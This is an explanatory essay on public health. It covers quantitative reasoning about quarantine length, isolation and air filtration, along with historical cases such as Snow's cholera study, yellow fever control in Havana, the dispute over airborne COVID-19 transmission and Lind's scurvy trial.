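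Lauer and colleagues assumed that incubation periods follow a log-normal curve, which fits other respiratory viruses well. The logarithms of the periods then follow a bell curve, so a few people take much longer than average to develop symptoms. The best fit had a median of 5.1 days, and 97.5 percent of those who developed symptoms did so within 11.5 days of infection. The spread was a factor of 1.52, so about two thirds of patients fell ill between 3.4 days (5.1 ÷ 1.52) and 7.8 days (5.1 × 1.52) after infection.

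To find what a seven-day quarantine misses, first work out how far seven days is from the median on the logarithmic scale:

ln(7 ÷ 5.1) ÷ ln(1.52) = 0.76 standard deviations

About 22 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The same calculation for other waits gives:

| Length of quarantine | Share of cases missed, 1 − F(t) |
|---|---|
| 5 days | 52% |
| 7 days | 22% |
| 10 days | 5.4% |
| 14 days | 0.8% |
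| 21 days | 0.04% |

Lauer and colleagues estimated that a seven-day quarantine would miss 21.2 percent of cases and a fourteen-day quarantine 1.01 percent. These figures differ a little from those given by the best curve alone because the researchers averaged over many plausible curves. On the most pessimistic of these, a fourteen-day quarantine would miss nearly 5 percent. The length of a quarantine depends on the patients who take longest to develop symptoms, and the data included few of them.

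How long people should wait depends on how bad it is to miss a case, as well as on the curve. Suppose that 10,000 people each have a 1 in 100 chance of having caught the virus, so that about 100 will fall ill. By Lauer and colleagues' figures, 79 do so in the first week, 20 in the second and one after that. The second week takes up to 70,000 days of people's time, or 3,500 days for each case found. A third week would take just as many days and find one case at most. If each person's risk were only 1 in 10,000, the second week would require 350,000 days per case. Lauer and colleagues suggested that more than fourteen days might be prudent for someone at very high risk, such as a health worker who had treated a patient without protective equipment.

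For other diseases, official sources usually give a range instead of a curve, so the next table is rougher. It shows what share of the people who will fall ill would do so before the end of a quarantine, for four lengths that include the seven days of Leviticus and the forty of Venice. The Ebola range comes from WHO, and the smallpox and measles ranges are those US health officials commonly use.

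| Disease | Time to symptoms | 7 days | 14 days | 21 days | 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plague | 1–8 days | Nearly all | All | All | All |
| COVID-19 (original strain) | Mostly 2–12 days | 78% | 99% | Over 99.9% | All |
| Ebola | 2–21 days | Some | Most | Nearly all | All |
| Smallpox | 7–19 days | Almost none | Most | Nearly all | All |
| Measles | 7–21 days to the rash, 14 on average | Almost none | About half | Nearly all | All |
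| Leprosy (Hansen's disease) | About 5 years on average, sometimes 20 | None | None | None | None |

Forty days is long enough for every disease in the table except leprosy, so it is a good rule for a city that cannot tell diseases apart and can tolerate the delay. For leprosy, no quarantine that people would accept is long enough. Doctors instead have to examine the patient's relatives from time to time over several years while the relatives go on with their lives.

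### Whether isolating the sick is enough

Most people in quarantine are not infected. Isolating only the visibly ill would confine far fewer people, but it is not always enough to stop an outbreak. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) worked out when isolating the ill is enough.

They wrote θ (theta) for the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear, or from people who never have any. Without any control measures, each patient infects R0 others, of whom θ × R0 catch the disease before anyone could know that the patient was ill. Isolation can only prevent the rest. If it prevents a share ε (epsilon) of the rest, the new reproduction number is

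R = R0 × [1 − ε(1 − θ)]

If a disease has an R0 of 3, 10 percent of transmission occurs before symptoms, and isolation is perfect (ε = 1), then R = 3 × [1 − 0.9] = 0.3, and the outbreak soon dies out. A less contagious disease, with an R0 of 2, keeps spreading if 40 percent of transmission occurs before symptoms and isolation is only 75 percent effective, because R = 2 × [1 − 0.75 × 0.6] = 1.1. Isolation would have to be more than 83 percent effective to bring this R below 1.

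Even perfect isolation leaves R at θ × R0, so isolation can stop an outbreak only if the average patient infects fewer than one person before symptoms appear. The table gives Fraser and colleagues' estimates for four viruses. The last column is the highest R0 times the highest θ, which is the worst case under their estimates.

| Virus | R0 | θ | R under perfect isolation, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
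| SARS | 2–4 | Below 11% | 0.4 |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | 2 |
| Pandemic influenza | Below 21 | 30–50% | 10 |
| HIV | Up to about 5 | Above 80% | 5 |

Fraser and colleagues concluded that SARS, a severe lung disease that spread to several countries in 2003, was the easiest of the four to control. The amount of virus in patients seemed to peak five to ten days after they fell ill, so hospitals had several days in which to isolate them. Smallpox was the second easiest. Isolating 90 percent of patients might not be enough, but the model predicted that tracing and quarantining their contacts as well could control an outbreak. Isolation starts only once people have symptoms, while quarantine also keeps infected people away from others before then.

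Influenza came out as very difficult to control, even with 90 percent of patients isolated and their contacts traced. The upper limit for its R0 comes from an outbreak in a boys' boarding school, where pupils live and sleep close together, so the worst case in the table is probably far too high for an ordinary town. But the timing is a problem whatever the R0. Symptoms appear after about two days, and by the time a health worker has telephoned a patient's contacts, some of them have already infected others. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, has the opposite timing and the same problem. Patients can feel well for years while they infect others, and Fraser and colleagues thought that isolation and contact tracing would have done little to stop the early epidemic. (By isolation they meant that AIDS patients would give up risky behaviour.)

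θ depends partly on people's behaviour. If patients stay at work for two days after they fall ill, transmission on those days is as hard to prevent as transmission before symptoms, so Fraser and colleagues include it in θ. θ also depends on what counts as a symptom. Smallpox begins with a fever, and the rash comes later. A patient who stays at home from the first day of fever will infect fewer people than one who waits for the rash.

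Measuring θ during an outbreak can mislead. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* explains that the share of transmission from people with few symptoms rises when patients are isolated more effectively. In the first example above, 10 percent of transmission happens before symptoms. Perfect isolation leaves only that transmission, so the share rises to 100 percent. An official who put 100 percent into the formula would conclude that isolation was useless, even though it had cut transmission by 90 percent.

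### Shorter quarantine with a test

A quarantine without tests relies on symptoms to show who is infected, which is why it takes so long. A test that detects the virus can find some infected people sooner. If people take a test on day t and it detects a share s of those who are infected but still feel well, the share of cases missed falls to

(1 − F(t)) × (1 − s)

By Lauer and colleagues' incubation curve, a seven-day quarantine starting at infection misses 22 percent of people who develop COVID-19 symptoms, because their symptoms begin later. If a test on the last day detects 80 percent of these people (an invented figure), the quarantine misses only 0.22 × 0.2 = 4.4 percent. A ten-day quarantine without a test would miss slightly more.

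Testing people on the first day and letting them go would not work, because the virus has to multiply before a test can detect it. Someone who caught it yesterday will usually test negative. The date of the test therefore matters, which a person who thought of the test as a certificate of health might not see. A late test also finds some infected people who will never have symptoms and whom checks for fever would miss.

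In December 2020 CDC used modelling of this kind to offer alternatives to its fourteen-day quarantine for COVID-19. People without symptoms could leave after ten days without a test, or after seven days with a negative test from the last 48 hours. CDC put the remaining risk that they would infect others at about 1 percent for the ten-day option and 5 percent for the seven-day one, with upper limits of about 10 and 12 percent. These figures measure transmission after release, whereas 1 − F(t) concerns the onset of symptoms, so the two are not directly comparable. Someone who falls ill on day 11 may already have spent part of their infectious period in quarantine.

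CDC accepted the somewhat higher risk of a shorter quarantine partly because it hoped more people would comply. Better compliance can easily outweigh the additional cases that a shorter quarantine misses. If half of exposed people complete a fourteen-day quarantine that catches 99 percent of cases, it catches about 50 percent overall. If 80 percent complete a seven-day quarantine that catches 95 percent, it catches 76 percent overall. These compliance rates are invented, and in a real outbreak they are harder to estimate than the incubation period.

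### Setting the period for Ebola in 2026

WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 17 November 2026. Kenya and Nigeria have also had cases. In October, Uganda ordered 21 days of quarantine, the top of WHO's range for the incubation period, for citizens returning from the Congo, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Orders 21-Day Quarantine for Citizens Returning From DR Congo* (2026). CIDRAP's *US aid workers quarantined in Kenya as CDC expands Ebola travel restrictions* reports that seven American aid workers who had helped with the outbreak went into quarantine in Kenya under a US policy.

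Countries also use the 21-day figure to decide when an outbreak is over. Kenya and Nigeria have each started a countdown of twice that, 42 days without a new case. The doubling allows for an unnoticed patient. Someone infected by the last known patient might fall ill on day 21 and infect a neighbour, who might not develop symptoms until about day 42. Uganda went through a countdown earlier in the year. Doran (2026), in *The Discipline of Waiting*, compares it to what a hospital goes through when a patient who sat unmasked in the waiting room for six hours turns out to have measles.

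Because Ebola passes only from people with symptoms, θ is close to zero. In principle, Ugandan travellers could therefore watch for a fever at home, as the nurse Kaci Hickox could in 2014. But Hickox knew what to look for, and a government may doubt that thousands of travellers would all report a fever on the day it began. A quarantine station shortens the delay between the first symptoms and isolation. Venice paid for the food, lodging and medical care of people in quarantine, but Uganda makes travellers pay for their own quarantine, which gives them a reason to avoid the checkpoints or hide where they have been.

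When θ is zero, the formula becomes R = R0 × (1 − ε). If R0 were 2, isolation would have to prevent only half of all transmission to stop the outbreak from growing. Even so, this has been very difficult in the Congo. Of the 720 deaths WHO counted there in the three weeks after 28 October, 452 happened outside treatment centres, often among young children, and many of those patients had probably never been effectively isolated. Health workers know when patients become infectious, but they have to reach them to isolate them, and WHO considers insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response.

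### When nobody has the numbers yet

When a new disease first breaks out, nobody knows F, θ or R0. Fraser and colleagues thought that investigators could estimate θ and R0 by tracing who infected whom among the first few hundred patients, but governments have to act before they have those estimates. In 1969 NASA quarantined the Apollo 11 astronauts and their moon rocks for three weeks in case they had brought back something alive. Three weeks is long enough for symptoms of many infections on Earth to appear, but nobody could tell whether it would be long enough for an infection from the moon.

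When a disease is new, its incubation period can usually be guessed from that of a similar disease. On 31 January 2020 the US government announced a quarantine of up to fourteen days for citizens returning from Hubei. There were no good estimates of the incubation period of COVID-19 yet, but fourteen days was the top of the range for both SARS and MERS, which are caused by related viruses. One of the first estimates came on 6 February, when *Incubation period of 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV) infections among travellers from Wuhan* (Backer, Klinkenberg and Wallinga, 2020) reported an average of 6.4 days, based on 88 people, with symptoms appearing within about eleven days in nearly all cases.

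Early data can make an incubation period look shorter or longer than it is. While an outbreak is growing, many people have been infected only recently, and those with long incubation periods have not fallen ill yet. Unless researchers correct for this, they will underestimate the incubation period. Occasional reports can have the opposite effect. The review *COVID-19* describes a patient with an apparent incubation period of 24 days. WHO suggested that a case like this could be a double exposure, in which the patient escaped infection the first time and caught the virus later. A government that set its quarantine by the longest recorded incubation period might have held everyone for an extra ten days because of one misdated infection.

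SARS was a good guide to the length of quarantine for COVID-19, but a very poor guide to θ, the share of transmission that occurs before symptoms. The average incubation period is about 5 days for SARS, and Lauer and colleagues estimated 5.5 days for COVID-19. But investigators of SARS had found no confirmed case of transmission from a patient without symptoms, while one early study of COVID-19 estimated that a third to a half of transmission came from people who had not yet fallen ill. With an R0 of 3, perfect isolation of the sick would reduce R to 0.33 or less for SARS, but only to between 1 and 1.5 for COVID-19.

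## Which measure to use: cholera, yellow fever and COVID-19

Even a quarantine of exactly the right length can fail if people do not carry the disease. British officials in the 1840s believed that people did not carry cholera, which killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1849. They accepted miasma theory, which held that decaying matter gives off foul air that causes epidemics. The idea goes back to ancient Greek doctors, who reasoned that when many people fall ill at once, the cause must be something they all use, and everybody breathes the same air.

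### Cholera and the London water companies

Edwin Chadwick was a leading member of the General Board of Health, which Parliament set up in 1848. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) explains why miasma theory appealed to reformers like him. It seemed to account for the high death rates in the undrained, stinking districts where the poor lived, and it justified cleaning them up. It also made quarantine look pointless, since holding a ship's crew at anchor would not clean the town's air. When the Board published its *Report on quarantine* in 1849, The Spectator wrote in *The Doom of Quarantine* that it was "almost impossible that any essential mistake can have crept in".

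The Board did have some evidence. Quarantine had failed to keep cholera out of Britain in 1831, and people who had never met a patient kept falling ill. Both facts fit a disease that spreads through water as well as they fit one that spreads through air, but few people considered that water might carry it.

The other half of the reformers' programme was to get filth out of houses. Londoners replaced their cesspools with water closets, which emptied through the sewers into the Thames. According to miasma theory this was progress, because the smell left the house. But several companies pumped drinking water from the same river. In *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855), John Snow noted that the Thames at Battersea was dirtier in 1849 than it had been at London Bridge ten years earlier, although Battersea is several miles upstream.

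Snow was a London doctor who specialised in anaesthetics. He knew how gases behave, and cholera did not seem to spread like a gas. He thought people caught it by swallowing something that patients passed in their faeces. In 1854 he persuaded local officials to take the handle off a pump in Broad Street, where many cases had clustered. Snow is famous for this, but the outbreak was already fading, so removing the handle proved little, and South London offered a much better test of his theory.

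Two firms, the Southwark and Vauxhall Company and the Lambeth Company, had competed there for years and laid pipes down the same streets. In 1849 both sold filthy river water, and cholera was worse in their districts than anywhere else in London. In 1852 the Lambeth Company moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton, out of reach of the city's sewage. When cholera returned in 1854, Snow went from house to house to find out which company supplied the homes of the dead. Many tenants did not know, because the landlord paid the bill. In those cases Snow took a water sample and added silver nitrate, which reacts with salt. The Southwark and Vauxhall water contained about forty times as much salt, so he could tell the two apart at a glance.

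The table gives deaths per 10,000 houses. The middle row follows University of East Anglia's *Snow's "Grand Experiment"*, and the others use Snow's counts.

| Period in 1854 | Southwark and Vauxhall | Lambeth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four weeks | 71 | 5 | 13 |
| First seven weeks | 315 | 37 | 8 |
| Next seven weeks | 588 | 116 | 5 |

(Snow printed 573 for the first figure in the last row, but 2,353 deaths in 40,046 houses come to 588.)

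Snow called this a "grand experiment", and it was close to one. Owners had chosen a water company years earlier, when the companies differed little, and about 300,000 people now drank one company's water or the other's, mostly without knowing which. *Conceptualising Natural and Quasi Experiments in Public Health* (2020) describes the allocation of houses as essentially random. Both companies supplied rich and poor people, in large and small houses. Above all, next-door neighbours breathed the same air, so miasma could not explain why one household died and the other did not.

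The table does not strictly compare neighbours, because each company's total includes all its houses, and Southwark and Vauxhall also served some districts alone, which might have been unhealthier for other reasons. According to the John Snow Archive, Snow could not get house counts for the mixed districts until 1856. But in the first mixed area he visited, 38 of 44 deaths were in Southwark and Vauxhall houses and 4 in Lambeth houses. Two adjoining parishes provide further evidence. In 1849, when both companies' water was bad, Christchurch had slightly more cholera than St Saviour's. In 1853, when Christchurch mostly had the new Lambeth water, its death rate was 43 per 100,000 people, against 227 in St Saviour's.

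Snow's theory could also explain why the ratio fell. A customer of the Lambeth Company could still catch cholera from a sick relative or a drink at work, and this became more likely as the epidemic grew.

A similar comparison arose by accident in Newcastle. *Fermenting Alvine Excretions as a Source of Disease* gives the town's cholera deaths per 10,000 people as 182 in 1831, 41 in 1849 and 178 in 1853. The town drank from the tidal Tyne in the first epidemic and from a clean stream in the second. In 1853 the stream ran short and the water company went back to the Tyne. It stopped after a public outcry, and deaths began to fall at about the time the river water left the pipes.

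Snow never identified the cholera microbe, and his measures did not require him to. If the cause is in the water, a water company can move its intake, and if soiled linen also carries it, the linen should be dealt with before it reaches a crowded port. The first London cases of 1854 were mostly among people who worked on the river, and came a few days after a steamer had brought home the dirty sheets of a sick officer from the Baltic Fleet. Snow thought that a few simple precautions with the fleet, in effect a small quarantine covering laundry as well as crew, might have kept cholera out of London that year.

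The Board of Health replied that it saw "no reason to adopt this belief". Jimenez and colleagues point out that the reformers had much to lose because they had spent years building the sewers that emptied into the drinking water. In 1866, eight years after Snow died, the East London Water Company let sewage back into its supply and 908 people died in a single week, according to *Simulating long-term impacts of mortality shocks* (2021). Even then, the medical officer tried to clear the company of blame.

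Miasma theory deserves some credit for London's sewers. In the hot summer of 1858 the stench of the Thames became unbearable, and Parliament paid for a huge new system to carry the city's waste to outfalls well to the east. It was complete by 1875. Its supporters wanted to get rid of the smell, but it also stopped sewage from flowing past the places where water companies drew their supply. Roman officials had similar luck when they drained swamps to get rid of bad air and also removed the breeding grounds of malaria mosquitoes.

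The bad-air theory had therefore justified both the sewers that spread cholera and the ones that helped to end it. They differed in whether they emptied above or below the drinking-water intakes. Someone who believed in bad air would care how many people lived near an outfall, but would have no reason to ask who drank the water downstream.

### Yellow fever: bedding or mosquitoes

The US Army took over Havana at the start of 1899, after the war with Spain, and Major William Gorgas soon became its chief sanitary officer there. The Delaware Academy of Medicine's *Yellow Fever* describes the accepted theory that the disease spread through bedding, clothes and other objects that patients had soiled. Gorgas had the city cleaned, which was a sensible response to that theory, but yellow fever killed 103 people there in 1899 and 310 in 1900. Thousands of Spanish immigrants had arrived without immunity,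 which helps to explain the rise, and cleaning the streets did not protect them.

The Cuban doctor Carlos Finlay had argued since 1881 that a mosquito carried yellow fever. He had let mosquitoes bite patients and then volunteers, but the results were unconvincing. The virus has to multiply inside the mosquito for about twelve days before a bite can pass it on, and Finlay had usually waited only a few days. Nobody knew about this delay, so his theory seemed to fail the test even though it was correct.

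In 1900 the Army sent a commission under Major Walter Reed to investigate. It began by letting mosquitoes bite people, including its own members. Jesse Lazear died of yellow fever, and James Carroll nearly did. The commission then built two small huts outside Havana to compare the theories.

The commission screened the first hut against mosquitoes and filled it with sheets, blankets and nightshirts soiled by yellow fever patients. Three men slept among the soiled items for twenty nights, and two further pairs did the same. All seven stayed well. Some of them later fell ill when the commission exposed them to infected mosquitoes or blood, so those men had not been immune.

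The second hut was clean, with a wire screen down the middle. The commission released fifteen infected mosquitoes on one side of the screen. A volunteer, John Moran, lay down there several times to be bitten, and had yellow fever by Christmas Day. Two men on the other side breathed the same air for eighteen nights and stayed well. As in the streets of south London, the people being compared shared the same air but differed in one other way, which here was their exposure to the mosquitoes.

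Gorgas turned to mosquitoes in early 1901. The species concerned, now called *Aedes aegypti*, lays its eggs in clean water in and around houses, so sweeping the streets had hardly affected it. According to an account in the KRAB Archive, an online collection, the authorities made it an offence to have mosquito larvae on one's property. Householders had to screen their cisterns and buckets or pour kerosene on the water, and army carpenters fitted taps to the bottoms of barrels so people could leave the lids on. Inspectors visited every house each month. They fined offenders five dollars, but returned the money to nearly everyone who fixed the problem.

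Isolation also changed. Health workers screened patients' rooms to keep mosquitoes out, and killed the mosquitoes in neighbouring houses. Under the old theory they would have burned or disinfected the bedding, but now they could just wash it.

The deaths from yellow fever in Havana, month by month, were:

| Month | 1899 | 1900 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| February | 0 | 9 | 5 |
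| March | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| April | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| May | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| June | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| July | 2 | 30 | 1 |
| August | 13 | 49 | 2 |
| September | 18 | 52 | 2 |
| October | 25 | 74 | 0 |
| November | 18 | 54 | 0 |
| December | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| **Total** | **103** | **310** | **18** |

Yellow fever usually subsided in the spring, so the low numbers from March to June 1901 are weak evidence. The second half of the year is much stronger evidence, because deaths fell to 5 from 279 a year earlier. American Heritage reports that the city was free of the disease for the first time in over a century. According to the James Lind Library, Oswaldo Cruz ran a similar campaign in Rio de Janeiro.

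Most of the fall in malaria deaths came before the mosquito-control campaign began. Deaths dropped from 1,907 in 1898, a year of war and blockade, to 325 in 1900. The KRAB Archive account compares the 151 deaths in 1901 with an average of 1,047 a year from 1898 to 1900, so the drop it shows includes this earlier fall.

Knowing the route also suggested a new treatment. If mosquitoes give people yellow fever, and survivors are immune, a doctor might use a few bites to cause a mild case that protects the patient. Doctors in Havana tried this in 1901. In a letter to Reed, quoted in University of Alabama Libraries' *Fighting Yellow Jack in Cuba* (2014), Gorgas reported that seven people had been bitten, six had fallen ill and three of those had died. He had hoped for "a means of giving mild cases which would protect". The commission's experiments had shown how the disease reached people, but not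 that a bite from a chosen mosquito would cause a milder case than any other bite.

The larger mistake was to assume that what was true of Havana was true everywhere. From 1916 the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, tried to eradicate yellow fever worldwide by attacking the mosquito in cities. The virus seemed at the time to live only in people and in one kind of mosquito, so a region without enough of those mosquitoes should have lost it for good.

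In 1932 investigators studied an outbreak in a rural valley in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo and found no *Aedes aegypti*. Over the next few years they worked out a second cycle, now called jungle yellow fever. Mosquitoes that live in the treetops and breed in holes in the trunks pass the virus from monkey to monkey. A woodcutter who fells a tree brings those mosquitoes down with it and may be bitten. If he travels while ill to a city that has *Aedes aegypti*, the old urban cycle can start again.

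Inspectors cannot cover all the tree holes in the Amazon where mosquitoes breed. City campaigns stop the returning woodcutter from starting an epidemic, but they cannot remove the virus from the forest. People who live or work near the forest therefore need vaccination, which has been possible since the late 1930s. During an outbreak in Brazil from 2016 to 2018, which killed more than 700 people, some residents attacked monkeys because they believed the animals were spreading the disease. The attacks protected nobody, since people catch the virus from mosquitoes. They also destroyed a useful warning, because monkeys often die of yellow fever before the first human cases appear.

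### COVID-19: droplets or air

Scientists identified the virus that causes COVID-19 within weeks, but disagreed for more than a year about how it spread. According to the droplet account, infected people spray drops that land on somebody's face or fall to the ground within a metre or two, and other people also pick up the virus from surfaces. According to the airborne account, infected people also breathe out much smaller particles, called aerosols, which hang in the air and build up indoors like cigarette smoke. The two accounts support only some of the same measures.

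| Measure | If large droplets carry the virus | If floating particles carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping two metres apart | Prevents most infections | Helps, but not enough in a stuffy room |
| Disinfecting surfaces | Useful | Little use |
| Plastic screens | Useful | Particles drift round them |
| Opening windows, filtering the air | Almost no use | Useful |
| Meeting outdoors | Safer only if people keep apart | Much safer |
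| Masks | A loose one stops most drops | A tight-fitting one works better |

*Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, a study of the dispute over airborne spread, recounts that the head of WHO called the virus airborne at a press conference on 11 February 2020. He corrected himself a little later and apologised for having used "the military word". On 28 March WHO announced on Twitter that COVID-19 was not airborne. It began to promote ventilation that November, which makes little sense if the disease spreads by falling drops, but did not state clearly on its website that airborne spread was important until December 2021. CDC posted a similar statement in September 2020, withdrew it after three days, and accepted the point in May 2021.

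In the meantime people acted on the droplet account. Jimenez and colleagues say that schools spent billions of dollars on plastic screens between desks, and cite evidence that such screens can increase transmission. Distance does reduce infection, as the droplet account held, but the account gave the wrong reason for this, and that reason led schools to install the screens.

Jimenez and colleagues trace the error to Charles Chapin, an American health official who published a book on the sources of infection in 1910. By then scientists had shown that cholera, malaria and childbed fever did not spread through bad air, and Chapin concluded that hardly any diseases did. He also had a practical motive, because he found it impossible to teach people to avoid contact with the sick while they believed that the air was full of infection. He observed that people usually catch respiratory diseases from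 someone close by and took this as evidence that droplets spread them. But floating particles are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so infection at close range could come from either.

American military researchers repeated the mistake in the 1940s. They spread out the beds in crowded barracks and found less illness. They took this as evidence that droplets spread the illness, because they assumed distance would make no difference to an airborne disease. Nobody demonstrated airborne spread of a major natural disease until 1962, when a team piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years. About three animals a month became infected. No animals became infected in a second group, which breathed the same air after ultraviolet light had killed the bacteria.

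### The five-micrometre error

Many official documents set the boundary between droplets and aerosols at a diameter of 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Anything larger supposedly fell to the ground within a metre or two. The engineer William Wells had published a much better figure, about 100 micrometres, in 1934.

In still air, a small particle falls at a speed roughly proportional to the square of its diameter. A particle of 5 micrometres takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres. One of 100 micrometres is 20 times as wide, so it falls about 400 times as fast and lands in about five seconds. A particle just over 5 micrometres wide would therefore have plenty of time to drift across a room. Drops also shrink as they dry, which keeps them in the air longer.

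The wrong number seems to have come from tuberculosis. Its bacteria have to get deep into the lungs to cause infection, and only particles smaller than about 5 micrometres get that far. In the 1960s tuberculosis was the only disease that doctors generally accepted as airborne, and somebody apparently confused the size of particles that reach deep into the lungs with the size of particles that float in the air.

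The mistake was visible in the documents. British guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) repeats WHO's definition of droplets as larger than 5 micrometres, and adds in the same sentence that a droplet of 5 to 10 micrometres can stay in the air beyond two metres. In September 2024 Barry Jones, a doctor who chairs an alliance of health workers' groups, told the Inquiry that government advisers had received the correct figure of 100 micrometres on 14 April 2020 and that it "was ignored".

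### Evidence from outbreaks

On 10 March 2020, 61 members of a choir in Skagit County, Washington, rehearsed together for two and a half hours. One had cold-like symptoms. Of the other 60, 52 became confirmed or probable cases, and two people died. The singers had used hand sanitiser and avoided hugs and handshakes. A few drops from one person's mouth could hardly have reached 52 others across a hall, although shared snacks and chairs might have infected some of them. Some researchers have since argued that several singers fell ill too soon to have caught the virus that evening. If so, the rehearsal infected fewer people than is usually thought, but airborne spread would still be needed to explain the outbreak unless a great many singers had been infected earlier.

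Outbreaks in quarantine hotels are harder to explain without airborne transmission, because some guests caught the virus from people they had never met, in rooms across a corridor. The main argument against it was that many people shared a room with a patient and stayed well, which seemed unlike measles. Jimenez and colleagues answer that the amount of virus people breathe out varies greatly, and that doctors had once used the same argument to deny that measles was airborne. Several of them had pressed WHO to change its mind in 2020, so they are not neutral historians, but that doesn't affect the physics of falling particles.

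In April 2024 WHO published its *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens that transmit through the air*. It acknowledges that experts in different fields had used "airborne" in different ways, which may have added to confusion. The new general term is "infectious respiratory particles", and according to RT Magazine it covers a continuous range of sizes with no line between droplets and aerosols. People can breathe in these particles near their source or far from it, or the particles can land on their eyes, nose or mouth.

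Agreement on terms has not settled how much each route contributes. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) concludes that the first British guidance was flawed because it assumed spread by contact and did not account for the extent of spread by aerosols. Jones's alliance, CATA, reads the Inquiry's full report as confirming that the airborne route is dominant, but notes that government witnesses varied in how far they accepted this.

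### How much does cleaner air help?

If people catch a disease from shared air, more clean air should reduce infections. A standard formula, the Wells–Riley model, gives a rough idea of how much:

share infected = 1 − e^(−D)

D is the average dose that people in the room breathe in, measured so that a dose of 1 infects 63 percent of them. It is proportional to the time they spend there and inversely proportional to the supply of clean air, whether that comes through a window or a filter.

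If all 52 infected singers in Skagit County caught the virus at the rehearsal, 87 percent of those exposed were infected, which corresponds to a D of about 2. Doubling the clean air would have halved D to 1 and still left 63 percent infected. Four times as much clean air, or leaving after a quarter of the time, would have reduced the figure to 39 percent. In a room where only 10 percent would have caught the virus, doubling the clean air halves the number of infections almost exactly. The model assumes the air mixes evenly, so it overstates the benefit of more clean air for someone talking face to face with a patient.

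Results in real buildings are much less certain, as Wells had already found. He put ultraviolet lamps high up in schoolrooms to disinfect the air, and measles and chickenpox fell sharply. Later trials in other schools had mixed results. Jimenez and colleagues explain that children in the successful trials met indoors only in class, while those in the other trials also shared school buses and caught the infections there.

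The largest recent trial may have had a similar problem. Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, randomly assigned English care homes to use portable air filters or continue as usual. Ninety-one homes completed the study. Staff put filters in the communal rooms and in the bedrooms of residents who agreed, kept them running on nearly all days, and recorded symptoms daily. Residents with filters averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, and those without averaged 1.04. After adjustment, the rate was 8 percent lower with filters, but the plausible range was from 36 percent lower to 33 percent higher.

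This rules out the halving of infections that the trial was designed to detect, at least for filters used in this way, but not a smaller benefit. If a third of infections came from air shared across a room and the filters prevented half of those, total infections would fall by 17 percent, well within the trial's range. (Both fractions are invented, because nobody has measured the first and the trial did not measure the second.) Carers also help residents wash, dress and eat, so a carer can infect a resident at close range, where a filter in the corner makes little difference. The bedroom filters ran on their quietest setting, and the researchers did not monitor the air, so they could not tell whether it stayed contaminated or whether residents caught infections in some other way.

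Residents who had filters only in the communal rooms spent 43 percent fewer days on antibiotics. Hay and colleagues think this was probably chance, since they tested many outcomes and most showed no difference.

Results from schools are more encouraging but harder to interpret. *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools*, a 2026 review, mentions a randomised trial in 95 Italian classrooms in which air purifiers reduced pollution by 28 percent and absences by 11 percent. Pupils might have missed fewer days because they caught fewer infections, or because cleaner air was better for their asthma. The difference may not matter to a school that only wants better attendance, but a school preparing for the next pandemic would need to know whether the purifiers reduced infections.

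Hay and colleagues estimate that filters for every care home in England would cost up to £154 million over five years and, on the present evidence, advise homes not to buy them. They still recommend ventilation, although their trial did not test it. A window that lets in as much clean air as a filter should remove about as many floating particles.

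## Which part of a remedy does the work: scurvy and vaccination

A school can replace an open window with a filter because it knows what both do to the air. Around 1860 the Royal Navy made a similar substitution without such knowledge. It had almost eliminated scurvy with lemon juice, then switched to lime juice, which seemed to be the same remedy or a slightly stronger one. Scurvy returned, and nearly sixty years passed before anyone worked out why.

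Scurvy results from a lack of vitamin C, which the body needs to make collagen, the protein that holds skin, gums and blood vessels together. Without the vitamin, gums swell and bleed, teeth loosen and old wounds reopen. Fresh plants and fresh meat contain vitamin C, but heat and air destroy it, and copper speeds up the damage. *A brief history of vitamin C and its deficiency, scurvy* (Hemilä, 2022) cites an estimate that the disease killed more than two million sailors.

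### Lind's oranges and lemons

In the spring of 1747 James Lind was the surgeon of HMS *Salisbury*. The James Lind Library records that 80 of the ship's 350 men developed scurvy during ten weeks away from shore. Lind picked twelve whose symptoms were much alike, kept them in one place on one diet, and gave each pair a different treatment. Harriette Chick, in *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* (1953), quotes the account he left. The daily treatments were:

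- a quart of cider
- three doses of elixir of vitriol, which is mostly dilute sulphuric acid
- three doses of vinegar
- half a pint of sea water
- two oranges and a lemon
- a paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients, with barley water soured with tamarind

The fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the men eating it was fit for duty, and the other soon recovered well enough to nurse the rest.

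The trial tested each treatment on only two men, but it gave evidence, which doctors missed for more than a century, that the acid in lemons did not cure scurvy. Vinegar and sulphuric acid are sour too, and the four men who took them did not recover.

Lind did not notice this, and he did not conclude that scurvy was a lack of fruit either. He gave the trial about three of the roughly 350 pages in *A treatise of the scurvy* (1753). Hemilä shows that Lind argued at length against the physician Bachstrom, who had proposed in 1734 that a lack of fresh vegetables was the only cause. Lind objected that people in the Scottish Highlands went without greens for months and seldom had scurvy. He thought that damp air was the main cause and that fruit and greens helped to cure the disease. He also recommended boiling lemon juice down to a syrup so that it would keep, but boiling destroys vitamin C. Maciej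 Cegłowski points out in an essay on his blog, Idle Words (2010), that Lind never tested the syrup.

Captain James Cook lost nobody to scurvy on his second voyage, from 1772 to 1775, but he had used sauerkraut, malt, citrus syrup and fresh greens from every landing place, so it was impossible to tell from his success which of them had worked. The president of the Royal Society favoured malt. Hemilä thinks the voyage delayed the discovery of the cure.

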